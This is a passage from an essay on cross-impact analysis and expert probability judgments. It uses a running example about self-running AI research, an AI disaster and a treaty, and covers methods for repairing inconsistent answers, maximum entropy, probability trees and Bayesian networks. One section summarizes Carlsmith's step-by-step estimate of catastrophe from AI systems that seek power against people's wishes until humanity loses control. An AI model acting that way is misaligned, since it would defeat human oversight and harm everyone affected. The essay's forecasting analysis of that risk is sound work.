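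A causal matrix also needs to specify which event comes first, and Gordon's simulation chooses the order at random. Consider R and T alone, with the expert's original numbers. In half of the runs the computer decides R first, and the probability that both events happen is 0.60 × 0.15, or 0.09. In the other half it decides T first, and the probability is 0.20 × 0.70, or 0.14. The average is 0.115, so across all runs P(T|R) is 0.19 and P(R|T) is 0.58, and each event makes the other slightly less likely. These results are consistent because they come from one count of simulated futures. But the expert said that a treaty makes R more likely, and the simulation reverses that judgment without any warning in the results.

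Salo and colleagues, by contrast, use a multiplier, P(A|B)/P(A), that is the same in both directions and does not indicate what causes what. They argue that this suits the judgments they want, since someone can say that two outcomes are unlikely to occur together without saying which prevents the other. The multiplier also covers shared causes, such as the fire that triggers both alarms.

Other measures of impact can differ by direction even when the probabilities are perfectly consistent. Gordon uses odds, meaning the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. One could also compare rainy mornings with dry ones, a ratio that Salo and colleagues considered and rejected, partly because respondents might find it harder to judge. For the rain and the late bus, the three measures give:

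| Measure | Late bus, given rain | Rain, given late bus |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability multiplied by** | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| **Odds multiplied by** | 4 | 7 |
| **Times as likely as without the other event** | 7 | 4 |

All six figures come from the same 100 mornings. The last two measures differ on which direction has the stronger impact, so unequal numbers for the two directions are not evidence that one event causes the other. Whether an impact is positive or negative doesn't depend on the measure, so if an expert says that R lowers the chance of T and T raises the chance of R, changing the scale won't make those judgments consistent.

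The multiplier is also much easier to test than a claim about what would have happened had someone intervened. Salo and colleagues suggest comparing the multipliers stated in old cross-impact studies with what later happened.

However, the multiplier can never exceed 1 divided by the larger of the two initial probabilities. R has an initial probability of 0.60, so its multiplier with any other event can be at most 1.67. An expert who says that self-running research would make a disaster "twice as likely" is therefore contradicting that initial probability. Roponen and Salo show that plausible multipliers can also conflict when events have several outcomes. In their example of an imaginary island's electricity supply, the joint probabilities for nuclear and renewable power add up to 1.014, although they can't exceed 1.

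The more serious problem with dropping causal direction is that the matrix can no longer be used to predict what a policy would achieve. Panula-Ontto contrasts Gordon with Michel Godet, a developer of SMIC. Godet mainly wanted to correct experts' probabilities and find the most likely scenarios, and a joint distribution is enough for that. Gordon also wanted to test policies by adding an action to the matrix and seeing what changed. In the table of 100 futures, learning that a treaty has been signed raises the probability of R from 0.60 to 0.70. A minister who mistook this increase for the treaty's effect would conclude that limiting training makes self-running research more likely.

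I think the symmetric definition is right for a matrix that has to be consistent, but not for choosing a policy. An analyst who needs to do both should also collect a separate matrix of causal impacts. *Cross-impact analysis experimentation* notes that some systems include one.

### How people judge conditional probabilities

Psychologists have found the same conflict with much simpler questions. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in *Causal Schemas in Judgments under Uncertainty* (1980), asked people about two events that might happen within five years: Congress passing a law to curb mercury pollution, and deaths attributed to mercury poisoning exceeding 500. Most people thought the law more likely if deaths exceeded 500 than if they didn't. Most also thought deaths less likely to exceed 500 if Congress passed the law than if it didn't, but no joint distribution allows both judgments.

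The pattern resembles that of a disaster and a treaty, in which harm leads governments to act and their action prevents harm. The respondents had only two events to consider, so a long or monotonous questionnaire can't explain it. Tversky and Kahneman attribute the pattern to people reasoning more readily from causes to effects than the reverse. I would add that some respondents may have assumed that the event mentioned first in the question had also happened first. If so, both of their answers are defensible.

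They also asked whether it is more probable that a girl has blue eyes if her mother does, or that a mother has blue eyes if her daughter does. The two probabilities are equal if blue eyes are as common in one generation as in the next. Of 165 people, 75 said they were equal, 69 said the first was higher and 21 said the second was. Most people who saw a difference gave the higher probability to the inference from cause to effect. Order can't explain this preference. Experts who share it when filling in a cross-impact matrix will fail the product check even if they understand the question.

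Herbert Moskowitz and Rakesh Sarin found in *Improving the Consistency of Conditional Probability Assessments for Forecasting and Decision Making* (1983) that people gave more consistent answers with the help of a table of joint probabilities, like the one for rain and buses. Such a table lets an expert see that both conditional probabilities depend on the same cell.

### Wording the question

Careful wording can rule out most of the misunderstandings. Each of these questions has only one of the meanings above:

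| Meaning | Question |
|---|---|
| **T judged alone** | Suppose neither R nor D happens by the end of 2030. How likely is T by then? |
| **T with everything considered** | Allowing for everything that might happen, including R and D, how likely is T by the end of 2030? |
| **T as evidence, in any order** | It is January 2031, and you learn only that T happened before the deadline. How likely is it that R also happened before the deadline, whether before or after T? |
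| **T as evidence, with T first** | You learn that T happened in 2028, when R had not yet happened. How likely is R by the end of 2030? |
| **T as an intervention** | Suppose both governments sign T in January 2027 for reasons that have nothing to do with the state of AI. How likely is R by the end of 2030? |

For a matrix that has to pass the product check, the analyst should ask experts for initial probabilities that take everything into account, and for conditional probabilities that treat the given event as evidence, whichever event happens first. Salo and colleagues come close by asking how many times more likely one outcome becomes "if it is known that" the other occurs. "Known" suggests evidence, but "becomes" could still make an expert think of one event changing another. It is safer to tell experts explicitly that either event may come first.

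The analyst should also ask experts to give a reason for each number. If an expert puts R at 0.30 given the treaty "because the labs would have to slow down", they have answered the question about intervention, and the analyst should ask again before entering the number in the matrix.

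## How can contradictory answers be turned into a consistent set?

Even experts who understand every question give some inconsistent answers, so somebody has to change the numbers. Programs can do this, but different methods give different results. In the AI example, the expert put the probability of a disaster (D) given a treaty (T) at 0.70. Three reasonable methods change that to 0.80, 0.84 and 0.95.

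### Correcting one answer at a time

The simplest methods deal only with answers that fail the range check. According to Schindler, Enzer assumed that the expert was right about the direction of the effect but wrong about its size, and so moved the answer to the nearest possible value. The expert's 0.60 for a treaty after a disaster is above the maximum of 0.50, so Enzer's rule would lower it to 0.50.

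*Cross-impact analysis experimentation using two techniques to revise marginal probabilities* (Mphahlele, Olugbara and colleagues, 2011) replaces an answer outside its limits with the midpoint of those limits. The limits here are 0 and 0.50, so the 0.60 would become 0.25, which discards most of the effect the expert described. An answer of 0.51 would also become 0.25, even though 0.50 would stand.

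Neither rule makes the whole matrix consistent. D and T, for example, would still fail the product check.

### Simulating many futures

Gordon's simulation works in odds. The treaty's initial probability of 0.20 is equivalent to odds of 0.25 (0.20 divided by 0.80). If a disaster raises the probability to 0.50, the odds become 1, so the disaster multiplies them by 4. Self-running research (R) lowers the probability to 0.15, which multiplies the odds by 0.71. Once the program has these factors for every pair, it does the following:

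1. It picks an undecided event at random and draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below the event's current probability, the event happens.
2. It multiplies the odds of the remaining events by the factors for that outcome. A second set of factors, which the analyst derives from the first, applies when an event doesn't happen.
3. It repeats these steps until it has decided every event, which produces one scenario.
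4. It starts again from the initial probabilities, plays many more times, and counts how often each event happened.

For example, if R and D both happen before the program reaches T, the treaty's odds are 0.25 × 4 × 0.71 = 0.71, a probability of 0.41.

Three events can come up in only six orders, so we can calculate the average result exactly, without random numbers. We used 0.50 for P(T|D) because the original 0.60 would make the probability of a treaty without a disaster negative. The final probabilities are 0.60 for R, 0.40 for D and 0.19 for T, almost exactly what the expert said.

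This is misleading. Gordon suggests that when experts have already allowed for the other events, differences between the initial and final probabilities can reveal inconsistent judgments, as well as the effects of larger combinations of events. Here the largest difference is only about 0.01, although all three pairs fail the product check. An analyst might not notice a difference that small, because in a simulation played 500 times, as Mphahlele and colleagues' was, chance alone typically moves a probability of 0.20 by about 0.02.

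The changes show up only when we count how often events happen together. In the simulated futures, P(T|D) is 0.41 and P(D|T) is 0.84, although the expert said 0.60 and 0.70. R and T made each other slightly less likely when the simulation contained only those two events, but with D included they make each other more likely, and P(T|R) is 0.23 instead of the expert's 0.15. This is partly because the program counts the effect of disasters twice. The expert's 0.15 should already allow for any disasters that self-running research brings, but the program multiplies the treaty's odds again when a disaster happens.

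### Assuming that the answers are consistent

Turoff's approach starts from the assumption that a person's estimates are consistent, and fits a formula to them. For the treaty, the formula is:

ln(odds of T) = γ + c₁ × P(R) + c₂ × P(D)

The weights c₁ and c₂ measure the influence of R and D, and γ stands for everything outside the event set. The analyst chooses the weights to match the conditional answers, then sets γ so that the formula returns the initial probability.

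When the probability of a disaster, P(D), rises from 0.40 to 1, the expert's probability for the treaty, T, rises from 0.20 to 0.60, and the logarithm of its odds rises by 1.79. Dividing this by the 0.60 rise in P(D) gives a weight c₂ of 2.99. Setting P(D) to 0 in the formula then gives the treaty a probability of 0.07.

This value can't be right, even though it looks sensible, because the expert's other answers require it to be −0.07, as we saw earlier. Turoff's formula can't produce a negative probability, so its output never shows that the expert's answers are impossible.

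In *Major Extensions to Cross-Impact Analysis*, Turoff and Bañuls (2011) accept this. They compare the formula to one physicists use for whether an atom is in an excited state, and say that such estimates of causal relationships "do not follow the probability calculus". This is defensible for someone who wants causal impacts, but it means the results don't describe a joint distribution.

To produce a scenario, Turoff takes the event whose probability is closest to 0 or 1, treats it as settled, recalculates the others and repeats. In the AI example, T is settled first, as not happening. That lowers D to 0.33, so D is settled as not happening either. R, which the expert put at 0.60, has by then fallen to 0.41, so the method ends with a single future in which none of the three events happens. Schindler objected that there was little reason to single out this scenario, since the most probable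 event need not happen first, or at all. As a safeguard, Turoff let people see how the model behaved and change their answers until they were satisfied with it.

Mphahlele and colleagues tested a simulation and Turoff's method on the same table of impact scores and the same three events, with initial probabilities of 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40. The final probabilities were 0.66, 0.57 and 0.40 in the simulation and 0.82, 0.12 and 0.40 under Turoff's method. In a second test with ten events, one event that started at 0.80 ended at 0.72 in the simulation and at 0.13 under Turoff's method.

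Part of the disagreement in the smaller test comes from the order of the steps. The 0.12 follows if the calculation starts by ruling out the third event, which has a probability of 0.40. Turoff's rule would start with the first event, because 0.70 is closer to 1 than 0.40 is to 0, and the second event would then end up at 0.27. The researchers concluded only that the choice of method can matter a great deal, and did not say which method was better.

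### Finding the closest fit

SMIC, the French variant from 1974, looks for the joint distribution closest to what the experts said. (Gordon credits it to Duperrin and Gabus, but Schindler names Duperrin and Godet, and Salo and colleagues cite a 1975 paper by those two. Gabus helped to develop another method that Gordon mentions in the same sentence, so this is probably a slip.)

The full test for consistency requires the scenario probabilities to reproduce every answer exactly. SMIC instead allows a gap between each joint probability that the experts' answers imply and the total probability of the matching scenarios. It uses least squares to find the scenario probabilities that minimize the sum of the squared gaps. The result is always consistent because the program searches only valid joint distributions.

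SMIC can also change the initial probabilities. Take D and T alone, and suppose the expert answers SMIC's extra question by putting the treaty at 0.20 if there is no disaster. The probability of a treaty and no disaster is then 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12. The two products for a treaty with a disaster are 0.24 and 0.14, and the best compromise between them is 0.19. SMIC would therefore raise the overall probability of a treaty to 0.12 + 0.19 = 0.31.

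Mitchell and Tydeman complained that many sets of scenario probabilities can fit equally well, so SMIC's ranking of the scenarios isn't unique. They proposed fitting the initial and joint probabilities directly instead. However, the constraints Schindler prints for their program include only one of the four inequalities that apply to three events, so the program could still return an impossible set of probabilities.

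To repair the AI example, suppose we keep the three initial probabilities fixed and fit only the joint ones. Each pair has two products, and the number with the smallest total squared distance from both is their average:

| Pair | Products | Repaired joint probability |
|---|---|---|
| **R and D** | 0.30 and 0.32 | 0.31 |
| **R and T** | 0.09 and 0.14 | 0.115 |
| **D and T** | 0.24 and 0.14 | 0.19 |

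Averages like these aren't always consistent, but here a joint distribution exists if the probability of all three events happening is between 0.105 and 0.115. A lower value would give the treaty-only scenario a negative probability, and a higher one would make all three events together more likely than R and T together.

The initial probabilities haven't moved, so dividing by them gives the repaired conditional probabilities. The last column below shows what happens if we instead minimize the squared changes to the conditional probabilities themselves:

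| | Expert's answer | Fit to joint probabilities | Fit to conditional probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P(D\|R)** | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| **P(R\|D)** | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| **P(T\|R)** | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| **P(R\|T)** | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| **P(T\|D)** | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| **P(D\|T)** | 0.70 | **0.95** | 0.80 |

Both repairs are consistent, but nobody believes the first one's value of 0.95 for P(D|T). The expert thought a treaty would probably follow a disaster, and this repair makes a treaty without a disaster almost impossible, because it puts a disaster in 19 of the 20 futures out of 100 that have a treaty. The repair set the joint probability only 0.05 away from each product, but dividing by P(T) = 0.20 turns that into a change of 0.25 in P(D|T).

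Fitting the conditional probabilities avoids this extreme, but it reverses the relationship between R and T. Each now makes the other more likely, whereas in the first repair each made the other slightly less likely. The expert had said both things. Which one the repair keeps depends on the choice of what to measure, and the rules of probability don't favor either choice.

### Adding one factor at a time

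Fitting every scenario at once soon becomes impractical. When Roponen and Salo tried it, workstations with 16 to 32 gigabytes of memory ran out once there were tens of thousands of scenarios. Their study of 3D printing had 177,147. They therefore build the distribution in stages:

1. Start with the initial probabilities of the first factor.
2. Add the second factor. Choose its probabilities under each outcome of the first so that they match the experts' answers as closely as possible and keep the second factor's initial probabilities exact.
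3. Keep that result, add the third factor in the same way, and continue to the end.

The method produces a full distribution even if the answers conflict. In the imaginary island example, the joint probabilities for nuclear and renewable power add up to 1.014, and the second stage finds the closest set that adds up to 1.

The drawback is that the order of the factors can affect the result, because later stages can't change earlier ones. In the earlier example, events A, B and C each had an initial probability of 0.50, which the expert lowered to 0.20 if either of the others happened. Fitting all three pairs together would raise every conditional probability to 1/3. Adding the events in the order A, B, C keeps the 0.20 for A and B but raises the conditional probabilities for the other two pairs to 0.40. If the analyst started with B and C, that pair would keep its 0.20 instead.

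Roponen and Salo used ten randomly generated distributions to test how much the order of factors matters, trying five orders for each. The differences between scenario probabilities added up to less than 0.03, much smaller than the likely errors in experts' judgments. But they had calculated the inputs from these distributions, so the inputs were consistent, and the test can't show how much order matters when answers conflict. They advise putting factors first if the later ones don't affect them. In the 3D-printing study, they began with the global industry, moved on to Finland and finished with the armed forces.

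The experts' answers in that study were inconsistent in many places. According to one row of the matrix, stable growth in the industry would raise or leave unchanged the probability of every possible level of printing costs. One of those levels has to occur, so if some become more likely, others must become less likely. The staged method still produced a distribution in 3.9 seconds on a laptop, using the experts' judgments about which factors did not directly affect each other. That distribution gave a 41 percent probability that 3D printing would play no major role in supplying spare parts, in peacetime or in a crisis.

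The fit can also show which answers to question. Roponen and Salo compare each stated multiplier with the one the fitted distribution implies, and flag the largest difference. They can also compare joint probabilities, which gives less weight to errors about rare combinations. In the AI example both measures flag D and T, but neither shows whether the 0.60 or the 0.70 is wrong.

### Preventing contradictions during the interview

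Salo and colleagues try to prevent contradictions by running the full test throughout the interview. Experts may give a range instead of a single number. The analyst ends up with all the distributions that fit their answers, and can report the highest and lowest risk among them. Schindler describes an earlier program by Sarin that also checked each answer and supplied limits for the next.

Suppose the AI expert had worked this way, starting with the two questions about R. After the answers of 0.50 for P(D|R) and 0.15 for P(T|R), the software would show that:

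- P(R|D) must be 0.75;
- P(R|T) must be 0.45;
- P(T|D) can't be above 0.475.

The expert, who believes that P(R|T) is 0.70 and P(T|D) is 0.60, would immediately find out that something was wrong. But the limits are set as if the first answers were correct. If the interview had started with the treaty, the software would have accepted the 0.70 and required P(T|R) to be 0.23. Experts should be free to revise earlier answers, or the matrix will partly reflect the order of the questions.

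The calculations also become difficult with many factors, as Roponen and Salo point out, which is one reason they developed their own method.

Lyly (2020), in *Eliciting Expert Judgements for Probabilistic Cross-Impact Assessment*, tried the approach of Salo and colleagues on a small scale, but checked for contradictions only after the interviews. Five students judged how the COVID-19 pandemic might affect teaching, students' performance and finances, and therefore how long students took to graduate. They rated each relationship from −3 to 3, and Lyly converted the ratings into ranges of multipliers.

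No joint distribution fitted the combined answers until Lyly widened the ranges for two pairs of factors and adjusted some others. Some of the final ranges were too wide to be useful. One ran from about 0.3 to 1.4, so a critical pandemic might have made a mixture of online and classroom teaching much less likely or somewhat more likely. Still, wide ranges show the uncertainty in the answers, which a repair that returns a single precise number would hide.

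### Asking the expert to decide

Gordon writes that only the participants can decide which judgment must change. For instance, the repair in the AI example kept the initial probabilities fixed, so it could resolve the conflict between D and T, the worst in the table, only by changing the 0.60 and the 0.70. But the mistake may be in the treaty's initial probability of 0.20. If the expert was thinking of a world without a disaster when giving that number, the overall probability of a treaty is 0.36, as we calculated earlier. The two products are then 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 and 0.36 × 0.70 = 0.25, which agree apart from rounding, so correcting that one number would resolve the conflict.

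The analyst can ask the expert about the contradiction directly, using counts because they are easier to discuss than conditional probabilities: "You expect a disaster in 40 futures out of 100 and a treaty in 20. Your answers imply that both happen in 24 futures, but also that both happen in 14. Which is closer?"

Suppose the expert replies that the 0.20 did allow for disasters, and revises the three pairs as follows:

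- **D and T happen together in 14 futures.** The expert had pictured a catastrophe that terrified both governments. But a long failure of payment systems could also cost $10 billion, and might lead only to lawsuits and national rules. A disaster in late 2030 would also leave no time to negotiate. The expert keeps P(D|T) at 0.70 and lowers P(T|D) from 0.60 to 0.35.
- **R and T happen together in 12.** The expert can't say whether self-running research would do more to discourage a treaty or to encourage one, and decides to treat the two effects as canceling out. The answer is then 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12, and neither event changes the probability of the other.
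- **R and D happen together in 30.** The expert had no strong reason for choosing 0.80 over 0.75 as the probability of R after a disaster.

The revised matrix is:

| | Probability of R | Probability of D | Probability of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Initial** | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| **If R happens** | – | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| **If D happens** | 0.75 | – | 0.35 |
| **If T happens** | 0.60 | 0.70 | – |

All three pairs now pass both checks, and more than one joint distribution fits them. A disaster still makes a treaty much more likely, since the probability of a treaty without a disaster is only 0.10.

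For D and T, the expert's revision is far from the repaired value of 0.19. The repair compromised between two answers as though they were equally wrong, whereas the expert, when asked, kept one and rejected the other.

Asking experts to revise their answers can be slow and may bias their judgments. Forty events have 780 pairs, so reviewing them all would take 13 hours even at a minute each. Experts may also accept whatever number would make the warning disappear, and Lyly cautions that a facilitator who points out impossible answers may bias the judgments. Some experts won't want to change anything, and an analyst can't make them agree. An automatic repair, by contrast, takes seconds, and anyone can reproduce it.

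It is probably best to use both. A program can settle differences small enough to come from rounding, such as the one between R and D, and then rank the remaining conflicts by size. The expert can then focus on the largest conflicts and on pairs where the two answers point in opposite directions. The analyst should show the expert the two conflicting counts without suggesting the repaired number, and should keep the original answers so that others can see what changed.

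If the experts are no longer available, as with an old study, automatic repair is the only option. The analyst should try more than one measure of closeness and report which conclusions hold under all of them. In the AI example, both least-squares repairs imply that a disaster makes a treaty more likely, but only one implies that self-running research does. This comparison doesn't show whether either repair would make the forecasts more accurate.

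## What do consistent pairs leave undecided, and can trees or networks settle it?

The expert's revised matrix is consistent, but it doesn't determine the probability that self-running research (R), the disaster (D) and the treaty (T) all happen. That probability could be anything from 0.06 to 0.12.

Call it x. The matrix fixes the joint probability of each pair (0.30 for R and D, 0.12 for R and T, 0.14 for D and T), so the probability of every scenario follows from x:

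| Scenario | Probability | If x = 0.06 | If x = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R, D and T** | x | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| **R and D only** | 0.30 − x | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| **R and T only** | 0.12 − x | 0.06 | 0 |
| **D and T only** | 0.14 − x | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| **R only** | 0.18 + x | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| **D only** | x − 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| **T only** | x − 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |
| **None** | 0.36 − x | 0.30 | 0.24 |

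A value below 0.06 would give the treaty-only scenario a negative probability, and a value above 0.12 would do the same to the scenario with R and T but no disaster. Every value from 0.06 to 0.12 reproduces all nine of the expert's answers exactly.

Even the most likely scenario depends on x. None of the events happens in the most likely scenario when x is at the low end of its range, and only R happens when x is at the high end. Godet wanted to find the most likely scenarios, but this matrix is not enough to identify them.

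The chance of a treaty in particular circumstances varies much more:

| Probability of a treaty if | x = 0.06 | x = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| **R and D happen** | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| **D happens without R** | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| **R happens without D** | 0.20 | 0 |
| **Neither happens** | 0 | 0.20 |

The expert said that R leaves the probability of a treaty at 0.20. But that is an average over futures with and without a disaster, so it is consistent with R having either of two opposite effects after a disaster. At the low end, R cuts the chance of a treaty after a disaster from 0.80 to 0.20, perhaps because the leading country refuses to give up its lead. At the high end, R raises it from 0.20 to 0.40, perhaps because a disaster is more frightening when nobody is directing the research. A diplomat planning for the aftermath of a disaster would want to know which is right, but couldn't find out by asking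 the expert only about pairs of events.

### How much is missing?

A joint distribution over 2ⁿ scenarios has 2ⁿ − 1 independent quantities, because the last probability follows from the others. A consistent matrix settles n(n + 1)/2 of them, which leaves

2ⁿ − 1 − n(n + 1)/2

undecided.

| Events | Needed | Settled by the matrix | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| **6** | 63 | 21 | 42 |
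| **10** | 1,023 | 55 | 968 |
| **40** | 1.1 trillion | 820 | 1.1 trillion |

These gaps don't affect every question. The probability of a disaster without a treaty is 0.40 − 0.14 = 0.26 whatever x is. The probability that at least one of the three events happens is between 0.70 and 0.76, which is precise enough for most purposes. So the analyst should first check whether the quantity they need depends on the missing information.

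### Reporting the range

If it does, the analyst can report the highest and lowest values that fit the answers. The linear program from the full test can find both. Salo and colleagues favor this approach for risk assessment, where an estimate may exceed the actual risk but should not fall below it. Suppose a government most fears a future with self-running research, a disaster and no treaty. The probability of that future is between 0.18 and 0.24, and a cautious government would plan for 0.24. (These limits treat the expert's nine answers as exact, so any doubt about the answers would widen them.)

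Roponen and Salo calculate a single distribution, but they also explain how to look for others that fit the answers equally well. For example, an analyst can search for the distribution that makes a chosen scenario as likely as possible, or the one with the worst expected outcome.

The analyst can also use a range to decide what to ask next. In the AI example, the analyst could ask for the probability of a treaty if both R and D happen, and tell the expert that only answers from 0.20 to 0.40 fit the matrix. An answer of 0.30 would make x equal to 0.09 and determine the probabilities of all eight scenarios. With ten events, the analyst would need 968 such answers.

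### Choosing one distribution

Many calculations need a single distribution. The usual choice is the one with maximum entropy, a principle that the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability over the scenarios:

entropy = −Σ p ln p

where p is the probability of each scenario. If the expert had answered no questions at all, entropy would be highest with 1/8 on each of the eight scenarios. If the expert had given only the three initial probabilities, it would be highest with the events independent of one another. With the full matrix, only x can vary, and entropy peaks where

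x(0.18 + x)(x − 0.04)(x − 0.06) = (0.30 − x)(0.12 − x)(0.14 − x)(0.36 − x)

The solution is about 0.096. The probability of a treaty is then 0.32 if both R and D happen, and 0.08 if R happens without D.

This choice amounts to assuming that the three events have no joint effect beyond their effects in pairs. *Understanding interdependency through complex information sharing* (2015) gives the general formula for yes-or-no variables, with a term for each variable and each pair but none for a group of three. In the AI example, a disaster multiplies the odds of a treaty by about 5.6 whether or not R happens, which the expert never said. If a disaster is more frightening once research runs itself, the factor should be higher with R than without it.

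For three yes-or-no variables, consistent pairs leave only one number undecided. *Information-theoretical analysis of the statistical dependencies among three variables* (2015) shows that any distribution with the same pairwise probabilities differs from the maximum-entropy one by a single constant, which is added to the probabilities of four scenarios and subtracted from those of the other four, like x in the table above.

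An oil-drilling problem shows the harm the assumption can do. A company had six possible well sites, each of which would lose money on average if drilled alone. But oil at one site made oil at most of the others more likely, so a good first well could justify drilling a second. Specifying the full distribution required 63 answers, which the company thought too difficult, so its experts gave only initial probabilities for each site and probabilities for pairs of sites. Montiel and Bickel (2013), in *Approximating Joint Probability Distributions Given Partial Information*, generated four million distributions that fitted those answers and used them to compare drilling plans.

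The best plan under maximum entropy earned an average of $13.3 million across these distributions. A plan based on the "analytic center", the distribution that maximizes the product of the scenario probabilities, earned $14.7 million. One reason is that the maximum entropy plan never drilled well 4. The experts had judged that well independent of each of the other wells individually, and maximum entropy also makes it independent of every combination of them. Montiel and Bickel point out that the company skipped the harder questions to save effort, which doesn't mean it had no idea about the answers.

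Montiel and Bickel acknowledge a limitation of their comparison. They gave equal weight to every distribution that fitted the answers, which favors whatever lies near the middle of the set. A plan's average profit across the four million distributions is the same as its profit under the average of those distributions. The plan that is best under that average therefore had to come first, and the analytic center was very close to it. The finding that the pairs left the choice of plan largely undecided is more robust. When Montiel and Bickel worked out the best plan for each of 160,000 distributions, they got 82,205 different plans.

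In the AI example, the rules give similar probabilities for a treaty after both R and D: 0.32 under maximum entropy, 0.31 at the analytic center, and 0.35 for the distribution with the smallest squared distance from uniform, another option that Roponen and Salo mention. But after a disaster, a treaty is less likely with R than without it under maximum entropy (0.32 against 0.44), while R makes no difference under the squared-distance rule. The expert hasn't said whether R matters after a disaster, so it would be a mistake to report either result as the expert's opinion.

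### Probability trees

A probability tree asks for the missing information directly. The analyst puts the events in order and asks for the probability of each one under every combination of the earlier outcomes. For R, D and T, there are seven questions. These answers fit the revised matrix, with x at 0.09:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| **R** | 0.60 |
| **D, if R happens** | 0.50 |
| **D, if R does not happen** | 0.25 |
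| **T, if R and D happen** | 0.30 |
| **T, if only R happens** | 0.10 |
| **T, if only D happens** | 0.50 |
| **T, if neither happens** | 0.10 |

Multiplying along a branch gives the probability of a scenario, so all three events happen with probability 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.09.

The answers to a tree can't be inconsistent. With three events, any seven numbers between 0 and 1 produce a joint distribution, because no two questions overlap. But a tree of n events needs 2ⁿ − 1 answers. Ten events need 1,023, and for 512 of those the expert has to imagine a different combination of nine outcomes. Forecasters who have used trees for AI risk have therefore kept to a few events or a few branches.

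The lack of overlap also means that a tree can't reveal a mistake. Suppose the expert in the original example had filled in a tree, putting the treaty at 0.60 in every branch with a disaster and at 0.20 in every branch without one. The overall probability of a treaty would be 0.36. If the expert believed it was 0.20, the conflict would go unnoticed, because filling in the tree doesn't require an overall estimate. The analyst should calculate the overall probabilities from the tree and ask whether the expert accepts them.

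### A single chain of steps

Many forecasts about AI follow only one branch of a tree. The best-known example is by Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the risk of a catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power against people's wishes. Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened:

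| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| **1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand power, and beat people at tasks that bring power** | 65% |
| **2. There are strong incentives to build them** | 80% |
| **3. Versions that won't seek power are much harder to build than versions that will but still look attractive to use** | 40% |
| **4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage** | 65% |
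| **5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power** | 40% |
| **6. The result is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces what civilization could become** | 95% |

The product is about 5 percent. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

A full tree for six events would need 63 answers, but the chain needs only six because it leaves out what happens if a step fails. For example, even without strong incentives to build such systems, someone might still build one out of scientific curiosity. Carlsmith therefore calls the product a lower bound and suggests adding a percentage point or two for other routes, which he judges to be minor. If they weren't, the product could be a poor estimate of the total risk even if every step were accurate.

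Critics object more broadly that estimates like this tend to be too low. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50 percent chance, which put Trump's chance of winning at about 2 percent. Once Trump had passed four stages, prediction markets gave him a 74 percent chance of passing the other two, whereas Silver's figures implied 25 percent.

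Yudkowsky identifies three problems with estimating an outcome's probability in stages. People don't revise their beliefs enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so adding stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

The AI expert could easily make the first mistake. Multiplying the initial probabilities of R, D and T gives 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.048, which is below the lowest value of x that the matrix allows. The correct calculation is

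P(R, D and T) = P(R) × P(D|R) × P(T|R and D)

and the last factor has to describe a world where research already runs itself and a disaster has already happened.

The usual reply is that the steps were already conditional. Carlsmith's steps are conditional, and so are those in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), which multiplies probabilities between 16 and 95 percent to reach 0.4 percent for AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Jeff Kaufman gave the same reply after Yudkowsky criticized his estimates for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), and he asked for more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. That request is fair, because one forecast that failed badly doesn't show how often such forecasts fail.

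But labeling a probability "conditional" doesn't guarantee that the person giving it has imagined the condition properly. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* makes this point about a blogger who multiplied the probabilities of five stages, each described as conditional on the ones before, and got a 2.6 percent chance of extinction or loss of control. The essay responds with a chain in which humanity has to survive superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years. Someone who thinks 99 percent sounds reasonable for any single year ends up with a 63 percent chance of extinction. A long chain tends to make whichever outcome needs every step look unlikely, and here that outcome is survival, so the risk looks large.

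Using fewer steps doesn't resolve the disagreement, which is really about AI. Carlsmith also gave a three-step version, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again comes to about 5 percent. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares put the same three steps at 85, 95 and 95 percent, which comes to 77 percent. Carlsmith's shorter version isn't an independent check on his longer one, because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent and had grown used to thinking in six steps.

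The multiplication is correct, and a chain is a good way to show where two people disagree, but the estimate it produces needs a separate check. A second person could estimate the probability of the final outcome directly, or break it down differently, before seeing the first result.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a compromise between a matrix and a full tree. The analyst draws an arrow from one event to another when the first bears directly on the second, making sure the arrows form no loops. The analyst then asks for each event's probability given only the events whose arrows point to it. Where two events have no arrow between them, the analyst is assuming they are independent, usually once some other outcome is known.

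Roponen and Salo's network for an imaginary island has no arrow between nuclear power and energy storage. Storage is useful mainly because wind and solar power vary. Once someone knows how much renewable power the island has, they learn nothing more about storage from knowing about its nuclear plants.

Such assumptions can greatly reduce the number of answers a network needs. If no event in a set of ten has more than two arrows pointing to it, the network needs at most 35 instead of 1,023. It also produces a complete joint distribution and, like a tree, can't be inconsistent.

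Suppose the analyst draws arrows from R to D and from D to T, on the theory that self-running research affects the treaty only by making a disaster more likely. The network needs five answers, all of which the revised matrix supplies. The probability of a treaty is 0.35 after a disaster and 0.10 without one. R and D happen together in 30 futures out of 100, and R happens without D in another 30, so

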